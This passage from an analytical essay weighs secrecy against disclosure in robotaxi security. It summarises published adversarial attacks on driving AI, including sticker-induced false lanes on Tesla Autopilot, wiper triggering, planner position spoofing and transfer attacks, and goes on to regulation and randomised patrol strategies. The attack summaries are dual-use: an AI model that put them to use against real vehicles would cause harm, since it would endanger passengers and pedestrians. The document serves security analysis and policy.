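Outsiders can do some of this work without going near a car. Waymo has published some of its driving recordings, which Alhuraish and colleagues used to study cut-ins, and anyone can train a neural network on recordings like these to predict what a car will do next. If the network reacts the same way as the car, even if it works differently internally, an attacker can look for weaknesses in the network and then try them on the real car.

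This depends on transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one system also works on another. Brodt (2021), in *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI*, argues that transfer makes secrecy meaningless as a defence for AI systems. He writes that malware designed to fool the attacker's own detector has a 30% to 70% chance of getting past the victim's.

Brodt gives no source for these figures, and they concern files, not cars. Even if they did apply to cars, between three and seven attacks in ten would fail, and a failed attack matters far more to someone standing in front of a moving car than to someone sending out files. Recordings of normal traffic also contain few of the odd situations an attacker might want to create, so a copy trained on them would be least reliable in those situations.

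Sometimes nobody needs to make a copy, because the developers have published the original. At a workshop in 2023, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, presented attacks on OpenPlanner 2.5, an open-source planner that a European shuttle programme uses on real roads. It gives each candidate path a score, made up of five weighted costs:

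C = w₁C(centre) + w₂C(transition) + w₃C(longitudinal) + w₄C(lateral) + w₅C(visibility)

The first two terms penalise straying from the central path and jumping between paths. The next two penalise the risk of collision along the direction of travel and to the side, and the last concerns visibility. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total. Knowing this, Roberts and colleagues chose to give the planner false or late information about the car's own position while the car was overtaking another vehicle in a simulation.

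Without interference, the car overtook successfully in 51.6% of 300 runs and crashed in 4.6%. A sideways error of 20 to 25 centimetres reduced the success rate to 24%, and with an error of about a metre the car never succeeded. When the position data arrived a second late, the car succeeded in 29% of runs and crashed in 41%. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it completed the manoeuvre about as often as it did without interference but crashed in 20% of runs, although Roberts and colleagues say that delays shorter than a second had little effect.

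A planner that fails almost half the time when nobody is interfering with it is an easy target. The attacker in this study has also already broken into the vehicle's internal network, so this is hacking and not an interaction attack. (PlanFuzz, another research tool, searches planners for weaknesses that somebody could exploit from the roadside.)

The experiment also doesn't show that secrecy would have protected the shuttle. Roberts and colleagues knew the full scoring formula, and they didn't compare their results with those of an attacker who lacked it. Somebody who can falsify a car's position can probably cause a crash without knowing how the planner scores possible paths.

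### Taking a car apart

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-documented attempt to uncover a manufacturer's secrets. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, examined a Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that needed human supervision, so the car was not a robotaxi, but the lab had much better access to it than anyone gets by watching a car from the pavement.

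The researchers used a flaw in the software to get root access to the Autopilot computer, which let them run and change anything on it. Tesla had not encrypted the firmware, the software built into the computer, so they could also take the programs apart and work out what each did. They could feed their own pictures to the neural networks and read the results. In a separate demonstration, they used their access to steer the car with a video game controller.

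Even with all this, the researchers didn't fully understand how the system made its decisions. Tesla had compiled parts of the neural network into a form that was hard to read, so they studied only its inputs and outputs. They did the same with the controller, which turned the network's results into driving instructions. They saw little point in working out the controller's rules when they could change the car's path by changing what the car detected.

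They therefore had to experiment, much as an outsider would. In one test they tried to make the wipers come on in dry weather. Autopilot scored each camera image for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. Several published attack methods were too slow, because every test on the car took at least a second. A method that made fewer assumptions about the network raised one image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with changes that a person could hardly see. The researchers later achieved the same effect by showing a pattern on a television in front of the car.

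The lane tests were more serious. To make Autopilot miss a lane marking, the researchers needed patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them. They had more success making it detect a lane that didn't exist. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection led the car into the oncoming lane.

The researchers found the weakness behind this by experiment rather than from the code. The car steered entirely by the lanes its cameras detected and didn't check whether a lane led the wrong way. The researchers might have discovered this without root access, but testing images directly on the car's computer surely made it quicker.

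The wiper and lane attacks don't require anyone to break into the target car, so a team can study one car in a workshop and use what it finds against others running the same software. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, Tesla said the lane attack was not a real-world concern because the driver could take over at any time with the wheel or brakes. That argument doesn't apply to an empty robotaxi, which has no driver.

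This kind of work has continued on newer hardware. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented *Back in the Driver's Seat* at a hackers' conference in Germany. They had gained root access to a Tesla Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its supply voltage, and could then extract code and user data. They needed physical access to the computer, which is easy to get for a car on public sale and much harder for a robotaxi.

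Some secrets get out without any technical effort. Employees change jobs, suppliers see parts of the design, and the law requires operators to disclose certain information to regulators. Waymo's rule against directing a car away while someone is standing nearby reached the newspapers because Fulop's group had phoned for help.

### What secrecy has achieved

The car hackers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek have spoken in favour of obscurity. In 2015 they showed that they could hack a Jeep, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. By 2018 they were working for Waymo's rival Cruise, and they described Cruise's defences at the Black Hat security conference. Lynch, an editor at the news site Fifth Domain, reports that Valasek called the strategy "security through obscurity".

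Most of the defences Lynch describes, though, would still work if attackers knew about them. Miller and Valasek had removed every incoming connection the car didn't need, which leaves a hacker fewer ways in even if he has the plans. They were encrypting messages between the car's components, and good encryption depends only on keeping its keys secret. The car also carried a map marked with stop signs and speed limits, so it would stop at a junction even if someone who knew about the map had removed the sign. All three measures would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but they wouldn't prevent someone from obstructing the car by standing in front of it.

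Better evidence for secrecy comes from tests of published attacks on cars that people can buy. Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried attacks from academic papers on commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Researchers had mostly tested these attacks on academic models whose workings they knew. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system but didn't work reliably on others, and the attacks overall succeeded much less often than the earlier papers would suggest.

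Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it remembers it for a while, even if the camera loses sight of it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it continuously as it approaches, since a single correct detection can undo his work. Earlier researchers had generally not allowed for this, so the manufacturers did benefit from their ignorance. But the memory makes hiding a sign harder even for someone who knows about it. (It should also make it easier to fool a car with a sign that isn't there, because one brief mistake may be enough.)

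So keeping the design secret can make an attacker's work harder and less certain, at least for a time. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, makes the general point that one aim of security is to increase an opponent's work, and that secrecy does this. A second aim is to make the defender more likely to notice an attack. Secrecy may help with this too, if it forces an attacker to make many attempts in front of a car's cameras.

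This should matter most to an attacker who plans to stop one particular vehicle and may get only one chance. If he misjudges how it will respond, the vehicle drives away and the operator knows that someone is targeting it. Swire's draft concludes something similar about complex systems such as power grids, where attackers can't rehearse a full assault and small probes won't show them how the whole system will respond. But someone planning to stop a robotaxi can rehearse on any other car in the fleet, so his attack is really a first attempt only if the response depends on something he can't reproduce.

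One such response is what an operator does when many cars get stuck at once. Until Walz's prank, few outsiders could have known that Waymo would disable rides until the next morning, and nobody could have found this out by testing a single car. Now that anyone can read about it, Waymo would have to change its response to surprise outsiders again.

For most other attackers, secrecy makes little difference. In a 2021 report for the European Union, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues note that attacks on the AI in a car may not require access to its internal systems. They add that the evidence came from theory and from experiments in controlled conditions. People have since stopped robotaxis on real streets using only cones or their own bodies.

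### When the secret gets out

An attacker who learns a rule that the whole fleet follows has learned it for every car. Until the operator has an equally safe replacement, it must either run cars with a known weakness or take them off the road. CERIAS similarly describes security that depends mainly on a secret as brittle, because it weakens as soon as the secret is out.

The operator may not know that it has lost the secret. CERIAS points out that an attacker who discovers how a system works and tells nobody can keep exploiting it until someone else notices. With an interaction attack, this could take a long time. A break-in may leave traces in the software, but a car that stops for a staged obstacle has behaved correctly, and its records may show only an ordinary stop. To detect the attack, the operator would have to notice repeated stops involving the same car, street or cargo.

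Secrecy can also leave most defenders unaware of a weakness long after attackers have learned of it. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, think this probably delayed cryptographic protection for the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

Researchers who want to help can only report the defects they find. Tencent Keen Security Lab reported the flaws it had used to break into Tesla's Autopilot remotely, and Tesla fixed them. Tesla had closed the flaw that gave root access by the time the lab published its 2019 paper. A manufacturer that makes its software harder to examine will keep out some attackers, but it will also keep out researchers like these. The researchers may well give up sooner than attackers, because they have jobs to lose and usually try to stay within the law.

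This argument is weaker for interaction attacks, because a report that a car stops for pedestrians gives engineers nothing to fix. But sometimes the car is more cautious than it needs to be, for instance when it stops for an object it could safely drive around. Engineers can correct this without endangering anyone, so reports of it would help them.

In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier also objects to hiding information about vulnerabilities or reliability. He argues that secrecy improves security only in limited circumstances, and that this isn't one of them. He was responding to the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2004 urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret because it feared that they would show terrorists where to strike. The nearest equivalent for robotaxis is a record of where and how often they get stuck. An attacker may need only one example,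 which he can see on the street, but a fire crew planning its route needs the whole record and can't get it by watching the street.

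## What regulators, investigators and other road users must be told

Regulators, investigators and other road users, like fire crews, need some of the knowledge about robotaxi behaviour that operators would like to keep from attackers. Regulators have to decide whether a car is safe enough to carry passengers, investigators have to work out why it hit someone, and pedestrians have to guess what it will do next. A company can give part of this knowledge to officials in confidence, but that does not help people crossing the road.

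### Crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the path to a comprehensive federal framework for autonomous vehicles as uncertain. For now, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learns about possible defects largely from crashes that companies report to it.

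NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and covers any crash on a public road in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company has five days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a tow truck had to remove a vehicle. Less serious robotaxi crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

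NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items, all of which NHTSA still sees in full: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which its makers intended it to drive itself), and the narrative (a written account of the crash). A company that wants to hide part of a narrative must bracket the exact words and justify the claim, which NHTSA can refuse.

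A company's confidentiality claim can keep data secret while it waits for NHTSA's decision. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a case in which a man seeking Tesla's data argued that the company's claims had expired because NHTSA had not ruled on them within 20 working days of his request. The judge disagreed.

An attacker would want to know the version, and might learn from a narrative how the car responded to something unusual. The operational design domain entry would be much less useful, since it records only whether the car was inside its limits.

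The order doesn't cover most of the incidents described so far, though, because it defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Under the order, Waymo doesn't have to report a car that sits behind cones for an hour without touching anything. NHTSA says it will also consider other information, including incidents that aren't crashes, but it has to get that information some other way, and it may know less about what happened than the man who trapped the car.

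### Permits and approvals in California, Europe and Britain

California requires more information before a company can carry the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and applicants must explain how their cars drive and how their staff support them. The DMV withholds much of this information if the company marks it as confidential, but publishes the collision reports that companies file during testing.

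A company that wants to test without a driver must also give police and fire services a plan that explains how to contact the remote staff, tell whether the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving mode, and move the car. Waymo posts its guide for emergency crews online. Someone pretending to be a firefighter could read it too, but it seems much more likely that a crew will be unable to move a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

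In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, explain that many of the technical requirements come from United Nations regulations, so that different countries can share them. Older rules typically set a test with a few fixed conditions. The newer rules for automated driving cover a wide range of conditions without limiting the possible tests, and the European Commission and national authorities can retest vehicles already in production. Regulators can therefore learn how a car behaves by putting it in different situations, much as an outsider would, but with proper equipment and a legal right to do so.

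UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping divides the manufacturer's documents into two sets. The manufacturer gives a formal description of the system to the technical service, which assesses the vehicle for the approval authority. The manufacturer keeps the confidential material and analysis data but must let the assessors inspect them, for example at its offices. This lets the assessors check sensitive details without holding a copy that someone could steal or request.

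Regulators can also benefit from secrecy. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the car assessment programme Euro NCAP announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can plan for the tests. They warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to standard test dummies without improving its response to pedestrians in different clothes. An authority that varied its tests without notice would get more reliable results.

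Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. It lets officials demand information from that company and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. The government must publish reports on how the vehicles perform overall, but the Act limits how officials may pass on what individual companies give them. Ministers planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the public will see.

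### Waymo's permit records

Waymo's lawsuit against the California DMV shows what happens when someone challenges a company's claim of confidentiality. Waymo applied for a deployment permit in early 2021 and marked its application as confidential. That October, the DMV told Waymo that a third party had asked for the records. Waymo supplied redacted copies, the requester objected to some of the redactions, and Waymo withdrew a few of them in January 2022. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court stopped it.

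Waymo sued the California DMV to protect details of how its cars handle emergencies and certain driving conditions, and how the company assesses the circumstances that lead to collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues The California DMV To Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022). Some of this could be useful to an attacker, but Waymo's stated concern was that competitors would learn about the design and operation of its cars, which it had spent years developing.

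The judge granted a preliminary injunction in February. California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice" (*Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*, Sacramento County Superior Court, 2022). Waymo had filed detailed statements about the harm it expected, and the judge had no evidence of fraud or injustice. She thought Waymo was very likely to win the full case.

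The judge had heard only one side, however. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the person who wanted the records never appeared. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) suggests that this absence was a key factor in the outcome. No one had told her why the public might need to know how a driverless car deals with an emergency, so she found no harm in withholding the information. A fire department or an injured pedestrian might have given her reasons to weigh against Waymo's claim.

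The case also shows that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough on its own to keep documents secret. Waymo had marked its documents properly, but the DMV was still ready to release them. A smaller company might not have been able to get a court order in time.

### Tesla's crash narratives

The *Washington Post* went further in a similar case and sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla asked the judge to keep its data secret, arguing that rivals could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*.

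Each side won part of the case in March 2026. The digest in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's version data and narratives. The judge was not satisfied that NHTSA had justified withholding other manufacturers' data, or that releasing Tesla's operational design domain entries would cause foreseeable harm. The court also wanted more information before deciding whether privacy justified withholding the crash locations.

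Two parts of the court's reasoning make it easier for a company to keep such data secret. The court looked at how Tesla itself treats the information, so it didn't matter if other companies were more open. It also gave weight to NHTSA's history of granting Tesla's requests for secrecy, because Tesla had come to rely on it, so an agency that routinely grants such requests can strengthen the legal case for granting more.

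Tesla was making the same kind of argument directly to NHTSA. On 9 March, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its data about eight reported incidents confidential. Tesla said that releasing the data would reveal what its software could do, what information its cars recorded and how it investigated incidents, and cause "substantial competitive harm".

Tesla also withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes until May, when it dropped its confidentiality claims over all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that it had been the only operator to redact every narrative in full. Waymo, Zoox and the others had already been publishing detailed accounts. Tesla feared that these rivals would learn from its reports, but they evidently considered publishing their own an acceptable risk.

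The narratives cover 17 crashes in Austin, Texas, from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward. In an eighth, a car reversed into the Tesla, and in a ninth, a dog ran into it. In six, the Tesla hit an object such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck while the driving system was in control, although one of these followed a puncture. In the other two, a remote operator had taken control. Electrek says most of the crashes weren't the system's fault, which fits this count.

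An attacker would learn little from these accounts, because they don't give the distance at which a car stops for a person or how long it waits before signalling for help. The most useful detail is probably that when a Tesla gets stuck, someone may drive it remotely.

The public learned something much more important from the same detail, that Tesla's remote operators had caused crashes. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a stuck Tesla over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third drove a car into a tree stump in Houston that May, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Anyone deciding whether to ride in one of these cars would want to know this, because people usually think of remote staff as a safeguard for cars that get stuck or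 trapped. Tesla's reports did not let them find out until ten months after the first crash.

Tesla could still withhold its next crash narrative. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the rules let companies redact details researchers need to understand a crash. It also cites its January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The survey shows strong support for reporting to regulators, but it doesn't show how much of that information people want published.

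In both disputes, the companies argued that disclosure would help competitors, and the courts decided on that basis. Trade secret law is therefore a poor guide to what an operator should hide from attackers. It can protect harmless information that might interest a rival, such as a sentence about a fence, but it offers no obvious protection for a dangerous fact with no commercial value.

### Whether a self-driving car should be recognisable

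Other road users need information they can take in while they wait at the kerb. The most useful thing to tell them may be that the approaching car drives itself.

Volvo once planned not to tell other road users which of its cars were self-driving. In October 2016 Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at the company, told the *Observer* that the self-driving cars in its planned London trial would look like any other Volvo. He expected other drivers to test marked cars by braking sharply in front of them or getting in their way. Volvo intended to lend up to 100 of the self-driving cars to ordinary families in 2018.

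In theory, the caution that people show towards human drivers, who sometimes fail to stop, also protects an unmarked autonomous car, which never has to drive dangerously itself. With 100 such cars among the more than two million in London, people would have had no reason to cross the road more boldly. On the figures used earlier for the game of chicken, they would have had a reason only once about nine cars in ten drove themselves.

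Leaving autonomous cars unmarked works only while people can't tell them from other cars. Volvo's trial cars would have had somebody in the driver's seat, but people can recognise a robotaxi by its empty seat, and a Waymo also by the sensors on its roof. Tesla's robotaxis are Model Ys, a common car, so they could be harder to pick out from a distance. Passengers still have to find the right car, and police officers have to know whether there is a driver to pull over. People would recognise even a perfectly disguised car if it stopped for someone and kept waiting long after a human driver would have sounded the horn.

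Evidence that markings change other drivers' behaviour is limited. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cut in closer ahead of Waymos than ahead of human-driven vehicles, but Waymos also drive differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recognising one. A better test would use the same car with and without a label.

In a 2018 experiment on a closed road, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues tested whether pedestrians respond differently to a car that appears to be self-driving. A passenger drove the car with a hidden joystick while a fake driver sat behind the wheel. In some trials the car looked ordinary. In others it had "self-driving" signs on the roof, or on the bonnet and door, and the fake driver paid no attention to the road. Each of the 24 participants met the car in 20 situations and showed when they would no longer feel safe starting to cross. Neither the smallest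 gap they would accept nor the stress they reported differed significantly between the marked and unmarked cars, although most said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them.

This is weak evidence that labels are harmless. The sample was small, only about half the participants believed that the car ever drove itself, and they had no time to discover that it would always give way. People may become pushier only with experience. The participants also had nothing to gain by delaying the car, so the result doesn't apply to someone who wants to attack a robotaxi. The man in Denver could tell from the markings which cars to stop.

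Markings could also make honest people safer. In at least four of the Tesla crashes, a vehicle ran into the back of a car that had stopped or was giving way. Electrek suggests that human drivers may not expect autonomous cars to stop when they do. If so, a driver who recognised one might leave more room, although nobody has shown that markings would have prevented these crashes.

The public seems to want self-driving vehicles labelled more than experts do. In a British survey of about 4,800 people by Jack Stilgoe's group at University College London, 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44% of the experts who answered the same question.

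Some manufacturers are starting to mark their automated cars. The engineering association SAE recommends blue-green marker lamps that show when an automated system is driving. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise ones. Its Drive Pilot system lets the person in the driver's seat look away from the road in some conditions, so the lamps can show a police officer why a driver is watching a film. They also show everyone else which cars are likely to give way, so a car that otherwise looks like any other loses the protection Volvo wanted.

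### What confidential disclosure leaves unresolved

If the public doesn't need certain information, giving it to an authority in confidence avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. An assessor can check whether a car sets off at a safe distance from a pedestrian without publishing the distance. The UN approach of inspecting sensitive documents at the manufacturer's offices seems better suited to this than California's, because an agency can't release a file it doesn't hold in response to a public records request.

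But it requires outsiders to trust the authority's judgement. Under the reporting order, NHTSA should have received a full account of the first remote-operator crash within weeks, in a monthly report, but the public had no way to ask what the agency was doing about the problem. An independent auditor could examine a company's code and publish a verdict, which would help if the auditor was competent and the company couldn't choose a lenient one. Even a good auditor would have trouble predicting a large neural network's behaviour from its code, so the verdict would still depend heavily on tests.

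When companies withhold the official record, people turn to less reliable sources. A June letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites former Tesla workers who had labelled videos from the company's cars. They described cars hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid a construction zone and nearly striking children. These accounts came out despite the secrecy, but a reader can't tell from them how often such failures happened or whether Tesla has fixed the cause.

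Confidential reports also don't reach other companies. If one operator finds that its remote staff keep hitting fences because they misjudge the car's width on a screen, every other operator with remote drivers should check for the same problem. They will know to check only if the regulator passes on the finding or the first company publishes it, and neither would have to reveal how the car decides when to stop.

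## Randomising routes, patrols and timing

An operator can tell regulators exactly how its vehicles choose their routes without letting an attacker know which route comes next, provided the last step is a random draw. If a driverless van carries cash from a depot to a bank, the company could publish its list of routes and the odds of each, and still nobody would know which one the van will take tomorrow. The draw works like an encryption key, since it has to stay secret only until the van sets off and the company can easily replace it every day. Random routing therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, unlike a secret driving threshold.

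Choosing between streets at random also puts nobody at risk, because the van drives just as carefully on either one. A car that decided at random whether to give way to pedestrians would endanger them whenever it didn't.

Say the van has three separate routes of similar length and leaves in one of six ten-minute slots, all equally likely. A gang that can block one street for ten minutes before somebody calls the police has a 1 in 18 chance of catching it. But if the gang can return every day without drawing attention, it has about an even chance of success within 12 days.

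Robotaxis have less freedom to vary their routes and timing, because passengers decide where and when to go. An operator can still randomise where empty cars wait and which of several similar streets a car takes. That would make it harder to ambush a particular car, but it would not have helped against the man in Denver, who doesn't seem to have been targeting a specific car.

### Why the odds have to be calculated

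Choosing between options with equal odds is often a poor strategy. Suppose a robot can guard only one of two gates each night. An intruder gains 3 if he gets through the first gate, 1 if he gets through the second, and nothing if he picks the guarded gate. He knows how likely the robot is to guard each gate, but not which one it is guarding that night.

If the robot guards the first gate with probability p, the intruder can expect 3(1 − p) there and p at the second gate. He will choose whichever is larger, so the operator should make the larger figure as small as possible. It does this by making them equal:

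3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75.

| | **Intruder expects at first gate** | **Intruder expects at second gate** | **Operator concedes** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always guard the first gate** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Flip a fair coin** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Guard the first gate with probability 0.75** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best mixed strategy, in the last row, concedes a quarter less than a fixed guard, even though the intruder knows the odds. The coin flip is worse than not randomising, because it leaves the valuable gate unguarded half the time. In this example, randomising beats a known fixed guard only if the robot spends more than two-thirds of its nights at the first gate.

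A secret fixed plan can do better than any of these for a while. If the robot always guards the first gate, an intruder who doesn't know this and tries that gate because it is more valuable gets nothing. Once he learns the plan, he gains 1 every night. Over 100 nightly attempts, the secret plan loses less than the best mixed strategy if it stays secret for more than 25 of them. It seems unlikely to stay secret that long, because each failed attempt shows the intruder where the robot was.

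The odds matter less if the intruder has something to lose. Suppose he loses 3 if he meets the robot, perhaps because he is arrested. He now gains nothing on average if the robot guards the first gate with any probability from 0.5 to 0.75, so even the coin flip would deter him. A guard known to stay at one gate would still let him gain 1, because he could avoid it every time. Randomisation therefore works best alongside penalties. Against a persistent attacker who risks very little, it can only reduce how often he succeeds.

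### Security games and Los Angeles airport

Researchers call this kind of problem a security game. The defender commits to a set of odds, and the attacker watches long enough to learn them, then picks the target that suits him best. Economists call games with this order of play Stackelberg games, with the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) shows with a small example that going first can be an advantage. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair of payoffs.

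| | **Follower plays C** | **Follower plays D** |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If both choose at once, the leader therefore plays A, the follower plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B in advance, the follower prefers D and the leader gets 3. Committing to a fair coin flip between A and B still makes the follower choose D, and raises the leader's average to 3.5. The paper's example ends there, but the leader can do slightly better. The follower keeps choosing D until the leader plays A more than two-thirds of the time, so playing A just under two-thirds of the time gives the leader an average of almost 3.67.

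Pita and colleagues built a program called ARMOR to solve a much larger game for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police didn't have enough officers to check every road into the airport or enough dogs to patrol every terminal. They began using ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and that November to assign dog units to terminals.

For each possible attack, the program takes into account how likely the police are to catch the attacker, how much damage he would do and what sort of attacker he is. A well-financed terrorist and an amateur have different payoffs, and the police estimate the probability of facing each. An attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch him. The largest game had 784 possible deployments of dog units across seven terminals, and ARMOR could solve it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds.

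ARMOR then draws a deployment at random using its calculated odds. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. ARMOR might send them to A and B 70% of the time and to each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. An attacker can't count on finding C open, and the checkpoints are still mostly on the roads where an attack would do most harm.

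In calculations by Pita and colleagues, weighted odds did much better than equal odds. Three dog units assigned by ARMOR scored higher than six assigned with equal odds, and on the Friday of the test week the scores were 1.37 and −1.47 respectively. But the researchers calculated both scores from the payoffs that ARMOR was designed to maximise, so ARMOR was almost certain to score higher. The result shows how wasteful equal odds can be if the payoffs are right, but it doesn't test the payoffs themselves.

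Before ARMOR, the police had alternated their checkpoints rather than choosing them with equal odds. A checkpoint used one day would not be used the next, and anyone could work out that pattern in a few days. ARMOR was surely harder to predict. In two weeks of records for the same shift, one checkpoint's share of deployments rose from 5% to 24%, so watching for a week would have given an attacker a poor idea of the following week.

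Police at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR made several arrests, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues accept that they can't credit the schedule for these arrests, because they had no comparison. The police might have found the same weapons by alternating. The deployment is good evidence that a working police force can use calculated odds day after day, but the evidence it gives that doing so prevents attacks is weak.

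### Robot patrols and what the intruder knows

A patrol robot's current position limits where it can be a few seconds later. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) describes four robots circling a 100-metre fence at one metre per second. If they are evenly spaced and never turn round, one of them passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder who needs 20 seconds to get through the fence can avoid detection by starting just after a robot passes.

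To prevent this, the robots turn round at random moments. They all turn together, which keeps them evenly spaced, and each turn takes time. The planner chooses only the probability that the robots carry on in the same direction. The method finds the value that gives the best chance of catching an intruder at the weakest point of the fence, assuming the intruder knows this probability and where the robots are.

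Randomising a patrol has a large drawback if the intruder doesn't know how the robots patrol. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, give an example in which there are 12 sections of fence between robots and the intruder needs 11 time steps to get through.

| | **Chance of detection at the weakest section** | **Average over all sections** |
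|---|---|---|
| **Robots never turn** | 0 | 0.917 |
| **Robots turn at random** | 0.429 | 0.575 |

A patrol that never turns around catches every intruder in 11 of the 12 sections but misses any in the remaining one. Agmon and colleagues prove that this is the best patrol against an intruder who picks a section blindly, even when turning takes only one time step. Robots that turn around spend time rechecking ground they have just covered.

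Which patrol to use therefore depends on what share of intruders know the pattern. If those who know it choose the weakest section and the rest choose blindly, the figures above imply that the patrol that never turns catches more people overall unless at least 44% of intruders know the pattern. An operator mainly worried about opportunists could reasonably keep that patrol. An operator guarding something valuable enough for people to study the site first should randomise, since the patrol that never turns never catches anyone who has studied it.

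Agmon and colleagues tested this on 68 computer science students, who played intruders in an online game. The students first saw a still picture of the robots, then five seconds of patrol before each choice, and finally had three minutes in which they could try as often as they liked and see whether they had succeeded. The researchers compared the simple patrol, the fully randomised one and a compromise that turned less often. (In two of the six set-ups the compromise never turned at all.)

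When students had only the picture, the simple patrol caught the most of them. After they had watched for five seconds, the three patrols did about equally well on average, though the compromise's worst result was better than the simple patrol's. In the three-minute games, the fully randomised patrol clearly beat the compromise. In places where the compromise never turned, it caught at least 30% of attempts over the whole game but only 20% after the first 30 seconds, by which time many players had seen the pattern.

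Most of the uninformed students picked one of the two middle sections between robots. In the set-up with 12 sections and 11 time steps, 28% picked the one section where the simple patrol would miss them, probably because they could see which way the robots were facing. The players lost nothing when a robot caught them, which made them persistent attackers. Real intruders might learn more slowly, because they can't fail repeatedly in three minutes and keep trying.

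Researchers later tried to make the models more realistic. *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol* deals with intruders who have partial knowledge. In *Non-uniform policies for multi-robot asymmetric perimeter patrol in adversarial domains*, Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus (2020) consider perimeters whose sections differ.

### Randomising a series of decisions

Sometimes the operator doesn't know who might attack or what they want, so it can't calculate odds from the attacker's payoffs. It can still try to make its vehicles as unpredictable as possible without letting their work suffer too much.

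This requires a measure of unpredictability, and the usual one is entropy. For a choice among several actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits. A certain choice has an entropy of 0, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely routes has 2 bits.

Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, apply this to machines that make one decision after another. They use Markov decision processes, models in which each action earns a reward and affects what situation the machine will face next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The total entropy of a policy adds up the entropy of all these choices, giving more weight to situations that the machine meets more often. The problem is then to

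maximise H(policy), subject to expected reward ≥ a chosen minimum.

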